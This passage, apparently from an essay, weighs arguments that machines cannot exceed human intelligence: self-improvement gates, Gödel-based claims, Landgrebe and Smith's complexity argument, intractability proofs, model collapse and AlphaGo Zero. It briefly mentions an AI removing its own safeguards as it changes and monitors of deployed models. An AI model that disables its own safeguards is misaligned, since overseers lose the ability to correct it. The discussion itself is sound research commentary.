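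A machine could also build a successor without proving anything about it. People do this when they release a new program because it did well in tests. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the Löbian obstacle and similar constraints limit recursive self-improvement "without precluding its existence". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly argues that no algorithm can certify once and for all that a machine with unrestricted power to modify itself will stay safe, but that this doesn't imply that such machines are unsafe.

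Tests also have limits. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate (an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed new version of a program) can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any gate, someone could write a new version that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Making the gate random or hiding its code doesn't remove the problem, although hiding the code makes such a version harder to write.

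The Gödel machine, a self-improving program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. If its proof system is sound, it never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can be fully reliable if it has a time limit and a fixed number of proposals to check, but only about scores within that limit, which can be misleading. Suppose a program can do ten tasks, but too slowly for the limit, so its score is 0. Each new version does one more task quickly but loses the ability to do another. After the gate accepts five versions in a row, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can do at all has fallen from ten to five. Retesting occasionally with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults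 a person, and Moser and colleagues state that their results don't rule out self-improvement.

These limits matter most to someone who wants a guarantee. Demski and colleagues, for example, want to be sure that an AI system won't remove its own safeguards as it changes. Requiring such guarantees might slow a machine's improvement or prevent it, but a machine could also change itself without them.

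### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas argues in *Minds, machines and Gödel* (1961) that machines can't match people, and that minds are therefore not machines. He uses Gödel's proof that for any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic, there is a formula that in effect means "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the formula, it would be false, and Lucas reasons that a consistent system can't prove anything false. So the system can't prove the formula, and the formula is true. Lucas argues that every machine is a system of this kind, and that a person can see the truth of a formula that the machine can't prove.

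The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he claims that mathematicians' ways of judging truth "are not simply rooted in the procedures of some specific formal system".

The usual reply is that Gödel's theorem shows only that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To go further, Lucas would have to know that the machine is consistent, which would be hard to know about a machine complicated enough to be a plausible model of a mind. People seem to have the same limitation. If Lucas believes the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently believe this sentence", he is inconsistent, and if he doesn't, he misses a truth that the rest of us can see. *Gödel, Tarski, Turing and the conundrum of free will*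 (2014) discusses this objection.

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in his 1951 lecture. In the passage reproduced in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), he held that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems of a certain type are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the mind was superior, but *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) quotes his admission that it is "not precluded" that some finite rule produces all the axioms people find evident. In that case, he thought, people could know only from experience, and not with mathematical certainty, that all the axioms were true.

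*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a result of this type, that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and human-level at reasoning all at once. Any accurate and trusted system is unable to solve some problems about itself that people can solve. People have this advantage because they assume the system is accurate, much as A outranks B in Alexander's theorem because A knows that B is truthful. The paper explicitly does not claim that human reasoning is strictly superior.

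Even if Lucas were right, the consequences for superintelligence would be small. A second machine could prove the first machine's unprovable formula at once if it had that formula as an axiom. The second machine would have an unprovable formula of its own, but it could still outdo every person at science, engineering and the design of other machines.

### Levels of computing power

In 2012 the logician Selmer Bringsjord argued against an intelligence explosion from the limits on what different kinds of machine can compute. A machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve fewer problems than a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Hypothetical machines at a third, higher level could solve problems no Turing machine can. Bringsjord held that a machine at one level can't create a machine at a higher level, so a chain of machines that starts with ordinary computers can't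 go beyond what ordinary computers can do.

The standard reply is that it doesn't need to, because two machines at the same level can differ enormously in intelligence, like AlphaZero and a program that moves its pieces at random. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, a survey of obstacles to self-improvement, reports a related argument by the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann. Wiedermann places an upper bound on human-level intelligence in a similar hierarchy and thinks future machines will remain subject to such limits. But he also expects them to solve the problems that people can solve, much faster and more reliably, which would be enough for superintelligence as performance.

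Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent is already as capable as that agent.

This argument depends on an unusual sense of "can". It is like saying that anyone who writes down the rules of chess has "put in" perfect play. If we credit a machine with everything its descendants will ever do, none of them will surpass it, but they may still surpass us. In the ordinary sense of "can", the program could solve the problem only after it rewrote itself.

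### Predictors that nobody can prove to be good

Shane Legg proved a limit on how simple a powerful learning program can be, a year before he and Hutter published their measure of intelligence. In his *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), a predictor is a program that sees the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes.

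No predictor can learn every sequence that a computer could generate. Given any predictor, a programmer can write a generator that runs it and outputs the opposite binary digit to each prediction. The generator is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a simple predictor always fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that learns every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more. Such predictors exist, and the simplest have a complexity only slightly above n.

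Legg then shows that when n is large enough, nobody can prove that any particular predictor is this powerful. Suppose a formal system contained such a proof. A short program could search the system's proofs until it found one, and then print the predictor that the proof was about. Besides a fixed amount of code, the program would need only the number n, which takes about 20 bits to write down if n is a million. The predictor would then have a short description, which is impossible for a predictor that powerful. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system and computer, such proofs become impossible once n reaches somewhere around 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

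The theorem doesn't rule out building a powerful predictor. A simple program can't produce a complex one from nothing, because of the bound on information, but it can produce one from enough data, as GPT-3's training program did.

The sequences that require complex predictors are also very unusual, because they are practically impossible to compute. Legg shows that a single simple predictor can learn every sequence that a program can generate fast enough, taking fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth digit from some point on, though this predictor would be far too slow to use.

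Legg concluded that developing very general prediction programs must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". Makers of language models work in much this way. They train a network, test how well it predicts and keep the changes that help, without a proof that it will keep predicting well.

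## Can people build intelligence without understanding how it works?

Premise 5 holds that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. If that were true, the developers of language models, who work largely by trial and error, would get nowhere. By itself, the premise implies only that building intelligence must wait until people understand it. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that people will never be able to build it, because mathematics will never capture what the brain does.

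### Systems that equations can't capture

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue from five premises:

1. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to be at least comparable in intelligence to a human being.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
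4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI is impossible, much as a perpetual motion machine is, and that people will never build a machine with even a crow's general abilities. They also rule out a runaway chain of better machines, because they think only an AGI could persuade people to help it with very complex projects, as the first machine in the chain would have to. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument, applies it to language models such as ChatGPT, and adds a chapter on the limits of physics.

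*An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) uses "complex" as a technical term. It contrasts complex systems with "logic systems", such as steam engines, laptops and trained neural networks, whose behaviour can be described almost exactly with equations. In a complex system, the variables themselves can change, as when a child learns to swim and gains new ways of moving. The parts also behave differently in different surroundings. Complex systems are also non-ergodic, meaning that the average over one long history is not the same as the average over all possible histories.

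The physicist Ole Peters devised a gamble that shows what can happen when the two averages differ. In each round, a player flips a fair coin, and their money is multiplied by 1.5 if they win or by 0.6 if they lose. The average wealth across all possible players grows by 5% a round, reaching about 130 times the original stake after 100 rounds. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so someone who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 has about half a percent of the stake left. The average is high because of a few extremely lucky players.

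*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), a later article that restates the argument, explains the gamble. The usual guarantees for machine learning assume that a system will meet the same distribution of cases in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith think human life never satisfies this assumption. However many conversations a developer records, the next may differ from all of them, so a low error rate in training doesn't guarantee that the system will handle the next one correctly.

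That is true, but a system can work without a guarantee. Someone who learned to drive in Ohio has no guarantee of coping with the traffic in Naples, yet many people cope. Some non-ergodic processes can also be modeled. The gamble is non-ergodic, and two numbers and a coin describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, which is fair. But their case then depends on how hard those systems are to model, not on a theorem about ergodicity.

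Landgrebe and Smith call themselves strict materialists and don't think that the brain is beyond physics. They claim that nobody can find out a complex system's equations and starting state, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew them. To simulate a brain exactly, someone would have to specify the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the surroundings that the brain keeps exchanging energy and information with.

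### Impossible, or only very hard?

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) objects that Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown the kind of impossibility they claim. They say they mostly mean mathematical impossibility, and one of their examples is the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because supposing that one could leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no such proof in their book, only many cases in which present methods fail and the opinions of eminent physicists that no better methods will come. He notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

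Rapaport also objects that a machine may not need a very good model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have it, and Rapaport would instead compare how many serious accidents self-driving cars and human drivers have. A model has to leave things out to be useful. A hot-air balloon pilot, for example, does better with a few facts about warm air than with a list of the positions of its atoms.

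Landgrebe and Smith deny that they required a perfect model. They say that nobody can model even a foraging parrot's response to a new situation, at any level of exactness. This argument is better, but it is no longer mathematical. They accept that language models are partial models of a complex system and get syntax mostly right. Experiments are needed to find out how much further partial models can go.

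Some of Landgrebe and Smith's predictions are specific enough to check. In 2021 they wrote that machines could not learn to hold real conversations, and that no one could build an agent that responds spontaneously for long, as people do. Language models have since passed the Turing test. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would not cope with token sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this was false when they wrote it, because nearly every paragraph a language model reads or writes is a new sequence. They may mean new *kinds* of problem, but then they need to say how new a problem has to be.

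Landgrebe and Smith also argue that high benchmark scores prove little. OpenAI audited 138 programming problems that one of its models had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. Memorised solutions inflate a score, while tests that reject correct programs lower it. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a faulty benchmark doesn't show that an ability is missing.

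The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that the only way to AGI is to emulate the human brain. Rapaport compares it to saying that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. AlphaZero plays Go better than any person without emulating a human brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such successes occur only in settings with fixed rules, unlike the open world in which people live.

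But by their own account, computers, programs and neural networks are logic systems too. A machine that designs better chips or writes better training programs works mainly on things that mathematics can describe, so their argument gives little reason to expect it to fail. Their remaining objection is that the machine would first have to persuade people to help, but AI developers who asked for the improvements would need little persuading.

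### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A different argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that building a human-like system by learning from data is intractable. They assume for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, so their proof doesn't depend on the brain being mysterious.

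They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is certain to exist. She needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program A that satisfies

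Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, A(s) is what the program does in it, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, a program that guessed at random would choose a human-like one 1% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program has to beat this by the margin ε(n), which can be tiny and may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

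A problem is intractable if every method of solving it takes an amount of time that grows faster than any fixed power of n. The difference is enormous even for modest sizes. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10^30. The theorem is that Dr Ingenia's problem is intractable, given the standard assumption that a large class of problems known as NP-hard have no fast solution. In outline, the proof runs:

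1. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone sees strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, although the two cases could hardly be more different.
3. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
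4. They could then test the resulting program on new strings. If it did better than chance, they would know that they were in the first case, and if it repeatedly failed, that they were almost certainly in the second.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So Dr Ingenia has no such method.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the AI systems of the next few decades will be at best "decoys", which look human in casual tests and go wrong in exponentially many situations. Anyone who thinks a system is very human-like, they add, isn't testing it critically enough.

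The problem is in the third step, as Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Dr Ingenia wanted a method that learns human behaviour, but the proof gives the method labelled strings that may have nothing to do with human behaviour. The labels could come from a cryptographic function designed to look random, and a method that fails on these might still work well on people. The theorem rules out only a method that works on *every* source of examples that a computer could efficiently imitate, and computer scientists had known since the 1980s that some simple functions can't be learned efficiently.

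Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it were sound, would also make it intractable to learn the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. The steps are the same when those labels are substituted for "human behaviour". Yet neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn which pictures are brighter than average grey, a task that requires adding up some numbers.

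To repair the proof, someone would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. They would also have to allow for a learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters all over a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat's ear looks like in each corner. Another way to repair the proof might be to find a part of human behaviour that can't be learned. People can encrypt messages by hand with a secret random key, and no program could learn to predict the result without the key. But few people would call a machine unintelligent because it couldn't guess a random key.

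Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour *can* be learned from data. Children do learn it, from far fewer examples than Dr Ingenia is allowed, so some learner with the right bias can learn it. But children's brains got that bias from evolution, and engineers have to find another source for the bias in their machines.

The theorem also concerns the wrong goal for a dispute about superintelligence, because Dr Ingenia's program has to do what people do. AlphaZero wins partly because it often plays moves that no human player would choose, and those moves would count against it as an imitation of a person.

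### Evolution, steam and flight

Evolution is the clearest counterexample to premise 5. It produced human intelligence by random variation and selection, with no designer who understood how intelligence works. Chalmers argued in 2010 that if evolution could do it, people should be able to too. Landgrebe and Smith object that people don't know how to imitate evolutionary pressure or every organism's drive to survive. They add that evolution is more complex than the intelligence it produced, so anyone who could emulate it would have no need to. This may be a good reply to a plan to re-run evolution, but evolution is still a counterexample to the principle that intelligence can come only from understanding.

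Still, evolution took billions of years and had a whole planet. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield estimates the energy needed to evolve human intelligence on computers. He multiplies the energy needed to simulate and test one creature by the size of the population and the number of generations. Simulating and testing a creature with as many neurons and connections as a person would take about 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), by his estimate. He allows a factor of a million for population and generations combined, which he calls very optimistic. The total is 100,000 exajoules, or nearly 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate.

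The estimate is extremely rough, as Winfield says, and it is for a method that hardly anyone proposes to use. David Patterson and colleagues calculated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, which is about a twenty-billionth of Winfield's total. GPT-3 was far from human-equivalent, but a much more capable system could take far more energy to train and still use less than Winfield's total.

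Engineers have often built things before anyone could explain how they worked. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of heat engines. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin on flight: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

The Wright brothers did understand some things very well. In 1901 they tested some 200 model wings in a wind tunnel they had built, because the published figures for lift had proved unreliable, and they worked out how to keep an aircraft balanced in the air. Their success shows that engineers can find out what they need by measurement, without a full theory and without copying birds, but it doesn't show that they can succeed in complete ignorance. Landgrebe and Smith regard turbulence as one of the simplest complex systems and as beyond exact mathematical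 treatment, yet airliners fly through it every day on wings whose own airflow is partly turbulent.

### Search in place of understanding

A designer who doesn't understand a problem can try a great many ideas and keep the ones that work, while one who does can reject most bad ideas without trying them. Trial and error requires a way to produce variants, a way to test which are better, and enough computation to repeat the process. The resulting design contains the knowledge of how to do the task, and the person supplies only a way to recognise success.

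In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that could distinguish a high tone from a low one, using 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip and no clock. A computer began with 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip, and bred the next generation from the best, with random changes. After a few thousand generations it had produced a circuit that worked almost perfectly, but Thompson could not fully explain how. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them.

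The circuit also had a weakness that Landgrebe and Smith would recognise. It worked reliably only over the range of temperatures at which it had evolved, and it did worse on a different part of the same chip. A search selects only for what is tested, under the conditions of the test. Someone who understood the circuit could have predicted where it would fail, but Thompson had to find out by trying it. He could have repeated the search at more temperatures, which is roughly what developers do when they train a network on more varied data.

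Modern training is a far more efficient search than Thompson's, which measured only how good each candidate was. Backpropagation calculates a separate correction for every weight, without anyone needing to know what the weight is for. Even for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the calculation takes only about three times as long as making the prediction.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the history of AI favours methods of this kind. Over 70 years, he wrote, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first and was satisfying, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods that used more computation overtook theirs. In chess, programs modelled on how people think about the game lost out to Deep Blue's enormous searches, and the same thing happened in Go twenty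 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed ones. Sutton thought the contents of minds were too complicated for people to write down, and that researchers should build in only the methods a machine can use to discover them.

If he is right, premise 5 is false, and attempts to build in an understanding of thought have often held the field back. Results since then have mostly supported him. GPT-3, released the following year, had much the same design as GPT-2 but over 100 times as many parameters, and it could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not. Later language models have continued to improve with more computation, both in training and while they work on an answer.

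The lesson needs some qualification, though. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people had put a good deal of ingenuity into the successful methods, including the design of convolutional networks. Better methods have also mattered a lot since then. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. In 2025, Sutton doubted that language models were a good example of his lesson, because they take in so much human knowledge from their training text. He would prefer machines that learn from their own experience. None of this restores premise 5, because the ingenuity went mostly into how networks learn, and very little of it depended on a theory of how people think.

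### Copying a brain

Attempts to build a mind by copying a brain have gone much more slowly, and they give Landgrebe and Smith better evidence. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Forty years later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does.

One reason is that the map shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another or whether it excites or inhibits it. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. Signals often failed to travel as the map suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. For the best models, researchers fill such gaps by fitting the model to data. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues simulated 136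 of the neurons inside a virtual body and adjusted the strengths of the connections to match recordings from real worms. The virtual worm zigzagged towards food.

Winfield estimates that a computer simulating a network the size of the worm's uses about 2,000 times as much energy as the living animal.

Fruit flies have recently overtaken worms as the main test. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model in which every neuron follows the same simple rule, firing when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed became active. The model also predicted which neurons are involved in cleaning the antennae, and experiments on real flies confirmed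 most of the predictions tested. In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body that walks, grooms and feeds, although separate control programs turn the brain model's signals into leg movements.

These are impressive results for a model that ignores almost all the differences between one neuron and another. But the model doesn't learn or simulate hunger or hormones, so it reproduces only some of a fly's reflexes. A person has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly.

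Janne Lappalainen and colleagues combined copying with search. They built a network with the wiring of 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system, then trained it to detect motion, letting the training set the cells' unknown properties. The model's neurons behaved much like those that other researchers had recorded in 26 separate studies. Much of what nobody had measured could be worked out from the wiring and the task together.

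People have built Go programs and language models without first emulating a brain, which is a strong reason to doubt Landgrebe and Smith's second premise. Anyone who thought intelligence had to come from an emulated brain could reasonably expect it to take a very long time.

### What developers know about their own systems

Developers can repeat any calculation that a language model performs, since they have all its weights, but they mostly can't explain why those billions of multiplications produce one answer rather than another. Interpretability researchers try to explain this by finding out what the activity inside a network represents and how one part of it leads to the next.

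In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a full account of how a network works has turned out to be hard to get, and that his team at Anthropic is focusing on safety research that could be useful within 18 months. One approach that is going well translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools on the systems it runs, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main protection against a dangerous model.

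So one of the leading developers builds highly capable systems that it can't fully explain. If intelligence means performance, this refutes premise 5. Landgrebe and Smith came close to granting the point in 2021, when they noted that attempts to explain programs as complicated as GPT-3 must often be fruitless, yet had no doubt that engineers had built it. A critic can still deny that these systems have real intelligence, but that is the simulation argument again, and developers' inability to explain how their systems work doesn't support it.

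Developers who don't understand how a system works also can't predict what it will do in a situation that nobody has tested. Thompson's circuit failed harmlessly when the room got too warm. A language model that controls a company's computers could do much more damage, and its developers may have no better way of predicting the failure.

Winfield applies the same requirement to machines. He thinks an AI could start an intelligence explosion only if it knew everything its whole design team knew, and then had insights they had missed. The AI would certainly need some ideas its designers hadn't tried. But the designers improved their systems by trial and error, without fully understanding them, and a machine that can write programs and read test scores can do the same.

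## Can a machine that learns from people become better than they are?

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. This suggests a more modest version of the source argument, that even if some machines can surpass their makers, a machine that learns to write as people do should end up about as good as those people. The makers here are everyone whose text was used in training, and surpassing each of them is much easier than surpassing all of them together.

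### The case for a ceiling

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* describes one person's view that language models can't exceed human intelligence because they learn from human writing. A good argument for this view is that training rewards a model for getting the probabilities right. If 70% of players in some chess position make a good move and 30% blunder, a model that learns perfectly from their games will also blunder there 30% of the time.

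*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version. Suppose each training example comes from a source picked at random, and the trained model picks its outputs with exactly the probabilities it learned. Its expected score is then the average of its sources' scores, which can't be higher than the best of them.

Training a model on its own writing seems to make the model worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each one. They then trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a collection the same size as the original, and so on for nine generations.

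The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles. When later generations saw none of the original text, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original, performance fell only slightly. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about who designed medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

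Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. The main cause is that a finite sample tends to miss rare things. If something turns up in one text in a thousand, a sample of a thousand texts has a 37% chance of not including it, and a later model that trains only on that sample can't learn about it. Each model also adds mistakes, which the next one learns as if they were facts. The researchers prove that collapse happens in a simple case. If someone repeatedly fits a bell curve to a fixed number of data points and replaces them with the same number of new points drawn from the curve, the width of the curve shrinks towards zero.

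Whether real data prevents collapse depends on how much there is and how developers use it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when generated text was added to the real text instead of replacing it. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. A survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on generated data, but cites a proof that training stays stable if the share of real data is high enough. Researchers also use "model collapse" to mean several things, so some of these results conflict less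 than they seem to.

The experiment is good evidence that training a model on everything its predecessor wrote, good and bad, does not improve it. It provides little evidence about what happens when something filters out the bad output first.

### Averaging out errors

The proof of a ceiling assumes that a model picks its outputs with the probabilities it learned, but developers can change those probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a model that gives a move a probability of 70% plays it 70% of the time. Lower temperatures favour the most likely moves more strongly, and near 0 the model almost always plays the most likely one. In the chess position above, it would almost never blunder, although 30% of the players it learned from did.

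In effect, the model takes a vote among its sources. Suppose that five judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 34.6%
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 25.9%
- All five are right: 0.6⁵ = 7.8%

If five judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 68% of the time. With 101 judges, it would be right about 98% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, however, the majority would be right 60% of the time no matter how many judges there were. If each judge made independent mistakes but was right only 40% of the time, a majority of five would be right just 32% of the time.

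Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small models on games from the website Lichess to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They did not give the models the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 1450 can expect to score about 93% against one rated 1000. At temperature 1, the models did not surpass the players whose games they were trained on.

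The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish, a very strong chess program, estimate the 1000 model's chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature raised that chance by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

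The 1500 model failed to surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its sources' errors were too alike, and they found that the moves in its training games were less varied than those in the other two sets. A player rated 1000 may be like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 2000 also knows things that no 1500 player does, and a vote among players rated 1500 can't supply that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues say their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

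In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated experts who wrote about it and were often wrong. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered over 80% of questions correctly. This is possible because the right answer can be the most common one without being the majority, if the wrong answers are scattered widely enough.

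Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also tested specialists who each knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough specialists, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. This is how a chatbot can discuss both cryptography and international law better than almost any one person, even if it is no better at cryptography than a cryptographer.

In their hardest test, no expert knew the answer. One expert might know where a person was born and another who governs that town, and the model was asked who governs the person's birthplace. It got 34% of these questions right, against 20% for guesswork, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. The model thus surpassed every one of its sources on these questions, though two of them could have found the answer by talking to each other. Abreu and colleagues note that their account doesn't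 cover the discovery of new skills.

### Predicting is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. A writer can put down whatever comes to mind, but the model has to work out what that will be. Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but the model sees the product first and has to factor it, which for large primes would mean breaking RSA encryption. The training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after the model has reached the level of the people who wrote the text.

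But training a model on a hard task doesn't ensure that it will learn to do it. In the discussion under the post, a defender of the argument agrees that we can't predict how close a particular system will get to the best possible score on a task from that score alone, and that this depends more on the system's design and limits. Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect language models to learn to factor large numbers. So his argument removes one reason to expect a ceiling at human level, but doesn't establish how far above that level a model will get, if at all.

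A more promising case is one where the model can find the pattern. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write case notes about a new disease they don't understand. A doctor records that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever. A model predicting the fever from the earlier notes will do better if it works out how the disease develops. The doctors didn't need to know this, because the information came from the patients. Human text contains much that its writers recorded without understanding, and a model can learn from that too.

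Getting a model to state what it has learned is a separate problem. A model that had worked out the disease would still write like a puzzled doctor if asked for more case notes, because that is the most likely continuation. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who plays someone else's errors without being prone to them herself. Training on prediction alone does not discourage this imitation.

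### Learning by winning

A system that learns from results doesn't have to copy anyone. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from the games of strong human players, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. The next year David Silver and colleagues published AlphaGo Zero, which, like its successor AlphaZero, used no human games. It learned like this:

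1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations, guided by the network. This search gives better probabilities than the network alone, and the program picks its move from them.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training then brings the network's probabilities closer to those of the search, and its estimates closer to the actual result.
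5. The better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. Within 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, 89–11.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It became better at predicting those moves than AlphaGo Zero ever was, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. In Go, at least, playing well is a different goal from playing like an expert, and a machine that pursues it can surpass human players.

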